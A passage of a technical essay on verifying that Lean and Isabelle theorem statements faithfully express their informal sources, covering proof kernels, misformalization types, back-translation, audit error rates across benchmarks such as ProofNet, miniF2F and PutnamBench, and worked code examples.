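# Checking formal theorem statements by translating them back into ordinary mathematics

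## What a proof checker certifies and what it leaves to a reader

A proof assistant is a program in which people write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language, and which checks each proof down to the basic rules of logic. A person could in theory do this checking by hand, but it takes so many steps that software does it instead, as the mathematician Thomas Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq), Mizar and HOL Light are all proof assistants. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular among mathematicians.

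In September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. Lean checks the proof's 13 million lines, so nobody has to read them. But Lean checks only that the proof establishes the statement at the top, not that the statement expresses what its author meant, so a person still has to read the statement. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) describes the human share of the work as verifying a single claim, that the Lean statement faithfully expresses the informal theorem. One way to verify this is back-translation, which means turning the formal statement back into ordinary mathematical language and comparing the result with the original.

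### The kernel

Most of Lean exists for the user's convenience. A user typically proves a theorem with tactics, commands such as "simplify" or "argue by induction", and Lean expands these into a proof term, a complete record of the argument in a very plain language. A small program called the kernel then checks the term. The guide *What is the kernel?* describes it as the minimum machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logic and check them for correctness. The kernel is deliberately small, and a user who trusts it need not trust the software that found the proof, however complicated or buggy that software is. This property is called the de Bruijn criterion. Isabelle gives a similar guarantee through the LCF approach, in which, as Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* explains, other code can create a theorem only by calling a few trusted inference functions.

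Kernels have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd N by 3N + 1. The proof exploited a gap in Lean's kernel. A week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug of its own. De Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the developers pushed a fix within an hour of the bug report. Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, as Paulson (2026) acknowledges in *Why is it all in the kernel?* Lean now ships with four additional kernels, one of which, con-leche, comes with a machine-checked proof of its own consistency, according to de Moura (2026) in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*.

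Checking a proof with more kernels doesn't detect a wrong statement, and wrong statements are much more common than kernel bugs. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found discrepancies between the formal and informal versions of more than half the problems in one popular benchmark. The Lean Language Reference's chapter *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of increasingly strong checks. The weakest is a pair of blue ticks in the editor, followed by a command that lists the axioms a proof relies on and a tool that replays stored proofs through the kernel. For each of these weaker checks, the chapter lists what the user must still trust, and the first item is always that the formal statement corresponds to its intended meaning. The strongest check is a program named comparator, which tests a submitted proof against a separate file of trusted statements,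 but someone still has to make sure those statements are right.

### Mathlib and the benchmark item

A formal statement is usually short because it uses definitions made elsewhere. For Lean, most of those are in Mathlib, a shared library that Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started in 2017. According to Hales, it contains nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines of code. To understand a formal statement, a reader therefore has to understand the definitions it uses. "Prime" and "continuous" mean whatever Mathlib defines them to mean, and even the minus sign has a definition that can surprise a mathematician.

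Many formal statements belong to benchmarks, which are sets of problems for testing automated provers. Each benchmark item pairs a source text, the problem in ordinary language, with a formal statement that has no proof. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 Lean statements, follows the usual layout. An English comment comes first, then a Lean theorem with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A solver replaces `sorry` with a proof, and the solution counts if the kernel accepts it without `sorry` or any other forbidden axiom.

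*Beyond Compilation* (2026) requires a formal statement to compile, leave out the proof, and express the same mathematical claim as the source text. Software can check the first two requirements. A statement that meets the third is faithful, and one that Lean accepts but that is not faithful is a misformalization. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) divide the path from problem to published score into five steps (problem, formalization, prover, kernel, reported metric) and find mathematical certainty only at the kernel.

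### Reading a theorem aloud

Here is a complete Lean theorem with its proof left blank.

```
theorem up_down (n : ℕ) : (n + 1) - 1 = n := by
  sorry
```

`theorem` introduces the statement, and `up_down` is a name with no effect on the meaning. `(n : ℕ)` means "let n be a natural number", with the colon standing for "of type". The next colon, outside the brackets, introduces the claim that (n + 1) − 1 = n. `:= by` introduces the proof, and `sorry` means that there isn't one yet. The whole statement reads "for every natural number n, (n + 1) − 1 = n, proof omitted". "For every" has no symbol here because Lean applies it to any variable declared before the claim.

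Suppose the source text is "(n − 1) + 1 = n for every natural number n" and someone formalizes it in the obvious way.

```
theorem down_up (n : ℕ) : (n - 1) + 1 = n := by
  sorry
```

Lean accepts this file with only a warning about the `sorry`, but the statement is false. Natural numbers in Lean start at 0, and subtraction on them stops at 0. The Lean Language Reference's *Natural Numbers* gives 8 − 20 = 0 as an example. When n = 0, n − 1 is 0 and adding 1 gives 1, so the equation becomes 1 = 0. It holds for every other n, so a reader who tries n = 5 won't notice the error.

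In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another has to return a natural number, so `n - 1 + 1 = n` fails when n is 0. A contributor to the Zulip Chat Archive (2024) calls this a "gotcha" that commonly catches beginners. The usual fix is to work in the integers by writing `((n : ℤ) - 1) + 1 = n`, where 0 − 1 is −1 and the equation holds.

Allowing variables to be zero can make a formal statement false even when it involves no subtraction. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives a one-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which the variables range over ℕ. The statement looks right and compiles, but it is false because ℕ in Lean includes zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

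### How a formal statement can miss its source

`down_up` is a misformalization because it is false while the source text is true. A formal statement can also fail to match its source in other ways, which differ in how useful a proof would be. The table gives a toy example of each, using the same source text and counting 0 as a natural number. An entry such as `(h : 0 < n)` is a hypothesis meaning "suppose n is greater than 0".

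| Formal statement | Relation to the source text | What a proof would show |
|---|---|---|
| `(n : ℕ) : (n - 1) + 1 = n` | False | No proof exists, and a disproof leaves the source text untouched |
| `(n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) : (n - 1) + 1 = n` | Vacuous: no natural number is below 0 | Nothing |
| `(n : ℕ) (h : 0 < n) : (n - 1) + 1 = n` | Weaker: omits n = 0 | The source text for positive n only |
| `(x : ℤ) : (x - 1) + 1 = x` | Stronger: covers negative numbers too | The source text and more |
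| `(n : ℕ) : (n + 1) - 1 = n` | Different | A true fact about something else |

Statement A is weaker than statement B if B implies A but A does not imply B, and B is then the stronger statement. Adding a hypothesis weakens a statement because it then covers fewer cases. Removing one strengthens the statement and can make it false. For example, deleting `(h : 0 < n)` from the third row gives the first row, which is false. Usage in the literature varies. Ammanamanchi and colleagues class missing hypotheses among the faults that leave a statement "weaker than intended". That description is correct for a missing conclusion, but a missing hypothesis makes a statement logically stronger.

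*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026) turns these relations into a procedure for grading AI-written Lean against a textbook. A language model judges whether the formal statement implies the source text and whether the source text implies the formal statement. If it finds that both implications hold, it grades the formal statement "faithful". If it finds that only the first holds, the grade is "stronger", which the procedure accepts because proving the stronger claim also proves the textbook's. If it finds that the first fails, the grade is "different", which includes weaker statements. This is strict but sensible for an audit, because a proof of a weaker statement leaves part of the textbook's theorem unproved.

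Implication alone is too crude a test, though. In logic a false statement implies everything, so `down_up` implies its source text and would pass as "stronger". True statements also cause problems. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026), in *SemantEq*, point out that "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" are logically equivalent in Lean, because Mathlib contains proofs of both and each implication can be proved without using its hypothesis. With a better prover, more unrelated pairs pass. When they asked a language model only for proofs that compile, it proved both directions for about two in five of the pairs that were not equivalent.

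They address this by requiring that each statement can be turned into the other through a chain of permitted steps, such as rearranging the logic, rewriting with an equation from the library, or substituting for a variable. Meek and colleagues handle the problem less formally, by asking the judge to check that the two statements are similar in meaning as well as that each implies the other. Calling a formal statement weaker or stronger than its source is useful only if "follows from" is restricted in some such way.

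### Back-translation

Li and colleagues compare one formal statement with another that experts already trust. Often no trusted version exists, and the formal statement can only be compared with the source text. In direct comparison, a judge reads the two against each other. In back-translation, a translator, nowadays usually a language model, first turns the formal statement into ordinary language, and a person or a judge then compares this rendering with the source text. *FMC* (2025) argues for back-translation because language models translate out of Lean better than into it, and because comparing two texts in ordinary language is comparatively simple. The translator should preferably be blind (not shown the source text), since otherwise it may write down what the theorem ought to have been.

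Whether a reader catches the error then depends on the translation. If the translator turns `down_up` into "for every natural number n, n minus 1, plus 1, equals n", the result is a natural reading of the symbols and matches the source text almost word for word, but it hides the error. If the translator instead writes "for every natural number n, including 0, take n minus 1, or 0 if n is 0, and add 1; the result is n", the reader can see that n = 0 gives 1 rather than 0.

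The first kind of rendering occurs in practice. LeanSearch, a search site that displays informal descriptions beside Mathlib's theorems, describes truncated subtraction of x and y as equal to "the standard mathematical notation" x − y. Mathematicians read that notation as allowing negative results, so the description hides the truncation, which is the one fact a reader checking the statement would need.

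### Recall and precision

Any check of this kind will miss some bad statements and flag some good ones, so it is measured by both recall and precision. Recall is the share of bad statements that the check flags. Precision is the share of flagged statements that are bad. If 20 of 100 formal statements are bad, and a check flags 30 statements of which 15 are bad, its recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and its precision is 15 out of 30, or 50%. The check misses five bad statements, and a reviewer who follows up every flag will examine 15 statements with nothing wrong. Both measures are needed because a check that flagged all 100 statements would have perfect recall but only 20% precision.

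Precision also depends on how common bad statements are. On 1,000 statements that include the same 20 bad ones, the check still catches 15. But at the same false alarm rate, it now flags about 184 good statements, so its precision drops to about 8%. Precision measured on a benchmark with many errors will therefore overstate the check's precision on a benchmark with few.

Recall and precision can differ widely in practice. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 look for six kinds of error in 92 problems by direct comparison, the model reached a recall of 0.91 and a precision of 0.24. It missed about one error in eleven, and roughly three in four of its flags were false alarms.

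Some papers score a check on the good statements it accepts rather than the bad ones it flags. Li and colleagues report 100% precision and 65.6% recall for their model-free search on this basis, because it accepted 242 of 369 equivalent pairs and none of the 934 others. If we count its rejections as flags instead, the same results give 100% recall and 88% precision.

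## How often benchmark and competition statements are wrong

Checking statements is more useful when more of them are wrong. Audits of Lean benchmarks have found anywhere from 4.8% to 60% of statements to be unfaithful. Some benchmarks are much worse than others. But auditors also search in different ways and disagree about which discrepancies to count, so two audits of the same benchmark can give very different figures.

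### ProofNet

ProofNet, which Zhangir Azerbayev and colleagues released in 2023, consists of 371 exercises from undergraduate textbooks with formal statements in Lean 3. Others later ported it to Lean 4, the current version. In *ProofNet fix*, a thread on the Lean community's chat forum, Poiroux (2024) estimated that more than 25% of the Lean 4 entries were inaccurate and that many of the errors came from the Lean 3 originals.

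The full count was higher. In *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found mistakes in 118 of the 371 ProofNet entries, or 31.8%. The paper later appeared at a conference as *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2025). They inspected two Lean 4 ports, both nearly literal translations of the Lean 3 files, and counted a formal statement as correct if it was semantically equivalent to the source text. They rewrote the faulty formal statements, left the source texts alone, and released the result as ProofNet#.

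A 2026 audit, *Ground False*, classed 204 of the 367 ProofNet statements it examined (56%) as unfaithful. Of these, 104 are mathematically false, and the other 100 fail to express the source text but are not false. The audit combined attempts to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language model's judgments of faithfulness, and human review. It also produced a corrected version of the benchmark, ProofNet-Verified.

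The gap between 31.8% and 56% is most likely due to the search method. A false statement such as `down_up` can look right to a careful reader, but a disproof in Lean is conclusive. The 104 false statements alone come close to the 118 errors of every kind in the earlier count. If the two audits covered the same statements, the earlier one missed at least 86 bad ones. Poiroux had warned in the forum thread that he was no expert in Lean or Mathlib and might have overlooked errors. Automation without a reader does far worse. The static checkers of Ammanamanchi and colleagues, which do not use the source text, certified only five faults in the original ProofNet.

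The auditors may also have applied different standards. One ProofNet exercise takes a linear map T on a finite-dimensional vector space V and asks for a proof that V has a subspace U which meets the null space of T only in 0 and which T maps onto the range of T. The formal statement omits "finite-dimensional". Ammanamanchi and colleagues list this as a missing hypothesis that the theorem needs, but the theorem is true without it. The axiom of choice, which Mathlib uses freely, gives every subspace of a vector space a complement, and any complement of the null space works as U. The formal statement is therefore stronger than the source text. An auditor who requires equivalence will mark it wrong, while one who accepts stronger statements, as Meek and colleagues do, will pass it. *Ground False* calls such judgments "inherently subjective", and the error count for a benchmark with many borderline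 items can depend heavily on the auditor.

There is some evidence that first readings are too lenient. Poiroux's group also published ProofNetVerif, a set of 3,752 candidate formal statements that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful. For *SemantEq*, Li and colleagues reviewed part of this set, looking only at pairs labelled "equivalent", and changed 102 labels to "not equivalent". This evidence is limited because they could not find labels that were too strict, and because they compared each candidate with a reference formal statement instead of the source text.

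### miniF2F

miniF2F contains 488 problems from high-school competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and is probably the best-known benchmark in the field. Ospanov and colleagues, who found discrepancies in more than half of it, checked every problem by hand and changed over 300 Lean statements. Only 16 of the 488 problems, about 3%, were unprovable as they stood.

These two figures are so far apart because the audit counted simplifications as well as errors. Many competition problems require the contestant to find a number and then prove it is correct. The Lean version often gives the number, leaving only the proof. Other formal statements cover only non-negative reals instead of all reals, or add a convenient assumption. The source texts had faults too, such as missing conditions and wrong answers. The 3% is therefore the relevant figure for concerns about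 impossible problems, while "more than half" is more relevant to the risk of proving the wrong problem.

Ospanov and colleagues released two repaired versions of miniF2F. In miniF2F-v2s ("simplified"), they corrected the mistakes and made each formal statement match its source text, including the answer. In miniF2F-v2c ("competition"), they restored the original task for problems from the IMO and the American Mathematics Competitions, so a solver has to pick from the multiple choices or find the answer itself. They describe both versions as fully verified, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues later used static checkers to certify eight faults in each.

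These are two of many copies in circulation, so an error rate for miniF2F means little without the version. Google DeepMind evaluated its prover AlphaProof on *MiniF2F*, a fork that drops all known false statements, strengthens many others to match the English, and attaches a source text to each problem to make misformalizations easier to spot. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list several more forks and complain that papers often don't name the one they used.

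### Olympiad and Putnam problems

*Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) compares the IMO problems in miniF2F with its own versions of the same problems. It reports at least three miniF2F statements that were strictly weaker than the source text or did not match it, and no such errors in its own versions. It gives no overall error rate.

Provers can now settle nearly every statement in newer collections, which gives a very good count of the false ones. *Maestro* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to prove Lean statements and, when one appears to be false, tries to disprove it instead. PutnamBench contains 672 Lean statements from the Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates. Maestro proved 669 of them and disproved two, leaving one unsettled, so two or three are false. On Lean-IMO-Bench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems, it proved 59 and disproved the other.

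The two false Putnam statements each contain a small error. Problem B3 from 2017 asks for a proof that f(1/2) is irrational, where f is a certain power series. The Lean version has `f 1/2`, which Lean parses as f(1) divided by 2. Problem B1 from 1974 concerns five points on a circle that form a regular pentagon. The formal statement requires only that some closed tour of the five points has equal steps, which is also true of an equilateral triangle with two of its corners counted twice.

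The rate of two in 672 covers only false statements. Statements that are vacuous or weaker than the original can also be proved, often easily, so the 669 proofs don't show that those 669 statements are faithful.

### The Isabelle record

Almost all of these figures are for Lean, and little has been published about errors in Isabelle statements. The main source is *ProofAug* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which tested a prover on the Isabelle part of miniF2F and corrected the test half along the way. It reports "many mistakes" in both versions then in common use, but doesn't say how many statements were changed.

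The corrections were mainly of two kinds. Some statements had typos in variable names or numbers, and most of those were unprovable. Others used natural numbers instead of integers, which matters because Isabelle, like Lean, truncates subtraction on natural numbers.

Their example is problem 6 from the 2001 IMO, where a > b > c > d are positive integers with ac + bd = (b + d + a − c)(b + d − a + c) and the task is to prove that ab + cd is not prime. The numbers 65, 50, 34 and 11 satisfy the equation, since both sides equal 2,760. But the original Isabelle version uses natural numbers, so b + d − a = 50 + 11 − 65 becomes 0 instead of −4. The right-hand side is then 92 × 34 = 3,128, the equation fails, and the theorem no longer covers this case. The formal statement is true but weaker than the olympiad problem, though it looks equivalent. Liu and colleagues changed the type to integers and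 rearranged the equation.

After the corrections, their prover's solve rate rose from 61.9% to 66.0%, or about ten more of the 244 test problems. Some of that gain may have come from extra attempts, because the prover was allowed more queries to the model when it scored 66.0%. They suggest that bad statements may be one reason Isabelle provers had fallen behind Lean provers on miniF2F. They later found that a version maintained by Meta's AI researchers had already fixed most of the same errors, and they submitted some of the remaining fixes to it.

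PutnamBench also has Isabelle and Rocq versions, but the Lean results are weak evidence about them. According to *claimcheck* (2026), the three sets of formal statements were written independently over different libraries, and for 63% of the problems that Lean and Isabelle share, the two statements don't contain the same number of numerals. A mistake in one language may not occur in another, and correcting the Lean file does not correct the Isabelle file. There is no figure for Isabelle comparable to the 56% for ProofNet or the 14% given below for research problems.

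### Research mathematics

*Formal Conjectures* publishes frozen subsets of its collection so that scores stay comparable over time. One subset has 100 statements: 50 solved research problems, 7 textbook problems, and 43 supporting facts that test definitions or build up their basic theory. After its release, the maintainers audited all 100 by combining later corrections with manual and language-model checks. They found 14 unfaithful statements. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were still valid problems at least as hard as intended, four were unprovable, and three were weaker than the source.

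The maintainers call 14% a lower bound, and the error rate for research problems is probably higher. Across the whole collection, about 98% of the supporting facts have proofs, so hardly any of them can be false. If all 14 errors were among the 57 research and textbook problems, the error rate for those problems would be about 25%.

Errors also turn up in the statements of famous open problems. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture says, roughly, that any smooth four-dimensional space with the same basic shape as a sphere is a sphere. *h1* (2026), which includes another audit of the collection, describes a formal version that omitted the Hausdorff condition, which requires any two distinct points to have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. Mathematicians normally include this condition in the definition of a manifold. Without it the statement is false, so a prover could have disproved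 it and appeared to refute the conjecture. A contributor has since added the condition, along with a Lean counterexample to the old version.

Even specialists who write every statement by hand often make mistakes. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months formalizing the main results of 50 papers from the Annals, a leading mathematics journal. They reviewed each statement in depth and then ran three rounds of AI audits, two with Claude Fable 5 and one with GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. The audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formal statements (22%) after the human review had passed them. The team checked the AI's findings and fixed the errors before release, and nobody had reported another by October 2026.

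In seven more papers, the AI found the published theorem itself was false as printed, mostly for trivial reasons. One theorem bounds a positive number by a multiple of the logarithm of ℓ, which fails when ℓ is 1 because the logarithm is then 0. The proof assumes ℓ is at least 2, and any expert would read the theorem that way. Browning and colleagues added such assumptions and consulted the papers' authors when the intended meaning was unclear.

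Maestro ran into the same problem in FATE-X, a benchmark of advanced algebra. Three of the six statements it disproved there were faithful translations of source texts that were themselves false. Comparing a formal statement with its source cannot reveal this kind of error, because the two agree.

### Good and bad curation

*Ground False* applied the method it had used on ProofNet to six other benchmarks and found that between 4.8% and 60.0% of their statements were unfaithful. The same types of error recurred across the benchmarks, and the paper attributes the differences in quality mainly to how the curators worked. Because one team used one method on all six, this spread is better evidence of real differences than a comparison across separate audits, which can differ in what they count.

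| Benchmark | Auditors | Unfaithful | False or unprovable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofNet, Lean 4 ports | Poiroux and colleagues | 118 of 371 (31.8%) | No separate count |
| ProofNet | *Ground False* | 204 of 367 (56%) | 104 (28%) |
| miniF2F | Ospanov and colleagues | Over half of 488, with simplifications | 16 (3%) |
| Formal Conjectures, frozen subset | *Formal Conjectures* | At least 14 of 100 | 4 (4%) |
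| *Annals* theorems, before release | Browning and colleagues | 11 of 50 (22%) | No separate count |
| PutnamBench, Lean | Li and colleagues (Maestro) | Not audited | 2 of 672 (0.3%) |

The rate of false statements, in the last column, varies most, from 0.3% to 28%. Falsity is also the fault that curators can do most about, because proving a statement rules it out. ProofNet's statements came without proofs, and the people who ported them to Lean 4 translated the code almost line by line, which preserved the old mistakes. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* run AlphaProof on new submissions before accepting them, and regularly run it across the existing collection to attempt proofs and disproofs. When a hard problem turns out to have a short proof or disproof, they look for a misformalization.

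They also ask contributors to test each new definition by proving some simple facts that should hold if it is right. More than a third of the collection consists of such supporting statements. Every submission also needs a human reviewer who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics. Even so, Browning and colleagues counted 511 corrections to misformalizations in the repository by 2 October 2026. The large number of corrections is partly a good sign, because errors in a neglected benchmark would go uncorrected.

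The *Annals* project suggests that human and AI reviewers miss different things. Its authors had strong mathematical expertise, experience with Lean, and time, but still passed 11 faulty statements that an AI audit then found. Nobody seems to have run a controlled experiment in which different teams curate the same problems by different methods, so it is hard to say how much each practice reduces errors. Difficulty also matters, because a theorem from the *Annals* offers many more opportunities for error than a school competition problem.

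### How errors distort scores

A false statement lowers scores, because no prover can solve it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues measured this effect by correcting 20 provably defective formal statements by hand and running two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, which were unprovable. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 3 of the 20 corrected versions, and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2.

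Those gains are small and come from a small sample, and most of the repaired problems were too hard for these provers. At that rate, if 5% of a benchmark's statements were impossible, such a prover's score would drop by less than one percentage point, while a prover that could solve every sound problem would lose the full five. False statements therefore matter more as provers improve, and on some benchmarks they are now nearly all that remains unsolved. Maestro solved 59 of the 60 problems in Lean-IMO-Bench, which is every problem that has a solution. The four unprovable statements in the frozen Formal Conjectures subset cap the score at 96%, but this makes little difference yet because the best published result is 68%.

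Weak statements have the opposite effect, inflating a prover's score because they are easier to prove than the problems they stand for. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues replaced the weakened statements in ProofNet with the repaired ones from ProofNet#, the pass rates of the provers they tested went down. A benchmark can contain both kinds of error, and they may partly cancel, so that the overall score looks reasonable even though many individual results are wrong.

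The miniF2F-v2 experiment shows how large the inflation can be when a system has to start from the source text, as a human contestant does. An autoformalizer translated the source text into Lean, a prover tried to prove the resulting statement, and people then compared the proved theorem with the competition problem. Ospanov and colleagues report that the best accuracy rose from 40% on the original miniF2F to 70% on miniF2F-v2.

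That comparison overstates the gain, because the two figures come from different pairs of models. The pair that reached 69.7% on the test half of miniF2F-v2s had scored 49.2% on the original, an improvement of about 20 points. These scores exclude proofs of drastically simplified problems. If every accepted proof counts, the same pair scores 77.5% on the original and 74.2% on miniF2F-v2s. It proved slightly fewer theorems after the repairs, but many more of them were faithful to the intended problems. Since the autoformalizer works from the source text and isn't given the benchmark's own Lean statement, the improvement must come mainly from better source texts. On miniF2F-v2c, where the solver also has to find the answers, the strict score was 61.5%.

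Errors also distort the evaluation of autoformalizers. A common method is to test whether a model's formal statement is equivalent to the benchmark's. If the benchmark's statement is wrong, a faithful translation fails and one with the same mistake passes. *Ground False* reports that this narrows the measured gap between models, because good translators cannot get full marks and weaker ones sometimes match an incorrect statement by coincidence.

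## Kinds of error and how each reads in English

Contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations in *Formal Conjectures*, and the maintainers have sorted them into six kinds on three levels. At the translation level, the formalizer mistranslated a source text that was accurate and explicit. At the underspecified level, the source text was accurate but left something out. At the source level, the text itself did not say what its author intended.

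| Level | Kind | What went wrong | Fixed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Misrepresentation | The formalizer changed the claim, for example by dropping a hypothesis or using the wrong quantifier | 140 (48%) |
| Translation | Semantic | The formalizer overlooked how Lean represents a type or an operation | 103 (35%) |
| Translation | Syntactic | Lean parsed the code differently from what the formalizer expected | 9 (3%) |
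| Underspecified | Implicit convention | The source text relied on something experts take for granted | 23 (8%) |
| Source | Reporting | The problem changed as people repeated it, usually through a typo | 15 (5%) |
| Source | Mathematical | The source text contained a mathematical mistake | 1 (0.3%) |

This classification records where an error came from, but anyone checking a statement by back-translation also needs to know whether the error will show in the English. An error is visible if a literal rendering, which spells out every quantifier and type, differs from the source text where the error lies. It is hidden if a correct and natural rendering can still match the source text because mathematicians read into the English an assumption that the Lean code lacks. It is unreachable if the formal statement and the source text agree but both miss what the author meant, so comparing a rendering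 with the source text cannot expose it.

### Errors that a literal rendering shows

In Erdős Problem 1054, f(n) is the smallest integer whose divisors, added in increasing order from 1, sum to n at some point. One part of the problem asks whether the limit superior of f(n)/n is infinite, meaning that f(n)/n exceeds every bound. The first Lean version had a bracket in the wrong place.

```
-- faulty
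atTop.limsup (fun n ↦ (f n : EReal) / n = ⊤) ↔ answer(sorry)
-- corrected
atTop.limsup (fun n ↦ (f n : EReal) / n) = ⊤ ↔ answer(sorry)
```

Here `⊤` means infinity, `↔` means "if and only if", and `answer(sorry)` is a blank that the solver fills with True or False. In the faulty version the bracket closes after `= ⊤`, so Lean takes the limit superior of a sequence of truth values instead of a sequence of numbers. Lean accepts this because Mathlib defines the limit superior for many ordered structures, including the truth values, with false below true. This limit superior is true exactly when infinitely many terms of the sequence are true.

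A literal rendering is therefore "f(n)/n equals infinity for infinitely many n". Anyone comparing this with the source text should notice the error, because f(n) is an integer and so f(n)/n is never infinite. The faulty question has the trivial answer "no", whatever the answer to the real one. But a translator who writes "lim sup f(n)/n = ∞" has silently corrected the misplaced bracket, which hides the error from the reader. Similarly, the PutnamBench statement with `f 1/2` becomes "f(1) divided by 2" if rendered literally, but "f(1/2)" if the translator corrects it.

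Misrepresentation is the most common kind of error, and many cases are slips of ordinary logic. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) lists slips that can occur when language models translate everyday reasoning problems into Lean, including wrong connectives, wrong quantifiers, reversed implications and misplaced scope. Most of these are easy to see in the English translation. If a formalizer writes "and" where "if … then" belongs, "every dog barks" becomes "everything is a dog and barks". If the scope of "for all" is too narrow, "if anyone complains, the shop closes" becomes "if everyone complains, the shop closes".

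A quantifier error in Erdős Problem 944 is harder to see because half of it lies outside the theorem. The problem asks whether, for every k ≥ 4 and r ≥ 1, there is a graph with chromatic number k and a further property involving r. (The chromatic number is the number of colours needed to give neighbouring vertices different colours.)

```
-- faulty
(∀ k ≥ 4, ∀ r ≥ 1, ∃ (G : SimpleGraph V),
  G.IsErdos944 k r) ↔ answer(sorry)
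-- corrected
(∀ k ≥ 4, ∀ r ≥ 1, ∃ (V : Type u) (G : SimpleGraph V),
  G.IsErdos944 k r) ↔ answer(sorry)
```

`SimpleGraph V` is the type of graphs whose vertices are the elements of V. The faulty version declares V earlier in the file, which makes the theorem a claim about every V. A literal rendering begins "Let V be any set. Is it true that, for all k ≥ 4 and r ≥ 1, some graph with vertex set V …?" The source text lets the graph be as large as it needs to be, so a reader should ask why V comes first. If V is finite, k can exceed the number of vertices, and then no graph on V needs k colours, so the answer is trivially "no".

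An idiomatic translation would start "for all k ≥ 4 and r ≥ 1 there is a graph G", which matches the source. A translator who sees the theorem without the earlier declaration is likely to write the same.

Omissions are visible in the English as long as the translator doesn't fill them in. One ProofNet exercise is to prove that a group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p dividing 312. (A Sylow p-subgroup is a largest subgroup whose size is a power of p.) In the Lean version, G is a group with 312 elements, and the conclusion is as follows.

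```
∃ (p : ℕ) (P : Sylow p G), P.Normal
```

The literal rendering is "for some natural number p, G has a normal Sylow p-subgroup". Comparing this with the source text makes it clear that the conditions on p are missing. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that p = 1 satisfies the Lean version trivially. Adding only "prime" would not fix the statement, because 5 does not divide 312, the order of G, so the Sylow 5-subgroup is trivial and therefore normal. An idiomatic rendering, "G has a normal Sylow subgroup", hides the omission, since mathematicians speak of Sylow p-subgroups only when p is prime and usually only when p divides the order of the group.

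A missing conclusion is easier to spot. In Problem 6 of the 1983 IMO, contestants must prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle and determine when equality occurs. The usual miniF2F version contains only the inequality. Any translation of it, literal or idiomatic, will also omit the equality case unless the translator recognizes the problem and adds that case from memory.

Some vacuous statements are also visible in English. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the example of an inequality about positive numbers a₁ < a₂ < … < aₙ, with the convention that aₙ₊₁ means a₁. The Lean version has n + 1 numbers, with the hypotheses that they strictly increase and that the last equals the first. Written out, this is "a₀ < a₁ < … < aₙ and aₙ = a₀", which is impossible when n is at least 1. A rendering that says "an increasing sequence, with indices read cyclically" would match the source but hide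 the contradiction.

A visible difference isn't always an error. ProofNet's Lean 3 version of the exercise from Axler's linear algebra textbook, discussed above, assumes only that V is a vector space over a field F.

```
[field F] [add_comm_group V] [module F V]
```

A literal rendering is "for any linear map L from a vector space V to a vector space W, V has a subspace U that meets the null space of L only in 0 and that L maps onto the range of L". The textbook requires V to be finite-dimensional, and a careful reader will see that the rendering doesn't. The theorem is still true without this hypothesis, because U can be any complement of the null space. Each vector v in V is then a sum u + k with u in U and L(k) = 0, so L(v) = L(u), and L maps U onto the range. A reader who notices the missing hypothesis by comparing the two statements still needs a short proof like this one to tell whether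 it matters.

A visible error can also go unnoticed. In one problem Kim and colleagues studied, the conclusion was about "a design by Max", but DeepSeek-R1 formalized the relation as `Adores`, so Max admired the design instead of making it. The reinterpretation was explicit in the model's reasoning. Any English translation of the Lean code would have contained the word "adores", yet the language model judging the formalization missed the change.

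### Errors that correct prose hides

FormalMath and similar collections contain statements that look exactly like their source texts. One source text asks for the smallest integer n such that 1/2 < n/9, and gives the answer 5.

```
theorem omni_theorem_2926 : IsLeast {n | 1/2 < n/9} 5
```

The obvious rendering is "5 is the least n with 1/2 < n/9", which matches the source in every symbol. But the code doesn't give the type of the numbers, so Lean takes them to be natural numbers, whose division rounds down. This makes 1/2 equal to 0, and n/9 is also 0 until n reaches 9. The least such n is therefore 9, and the theorem is false. As with truncated subtraction, readers can spot the error from a rendering only if it mentions the rounding.

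Most semantic errors are of this kind, and they are often in a definition rather than in the theorem. The definition below is meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 3x² + x + 5.

```
-- faulty
def Polynomial.HasOddCoeffs (f : Polynomial ℤ) : Prop :=
  ∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
-- corrected
def Polynomial.HasOddCoeffs (f : Polynomial ℤ) : Prop :=
  ∀ i ≤ f.natDegree, Odd (f.coeff i)
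```

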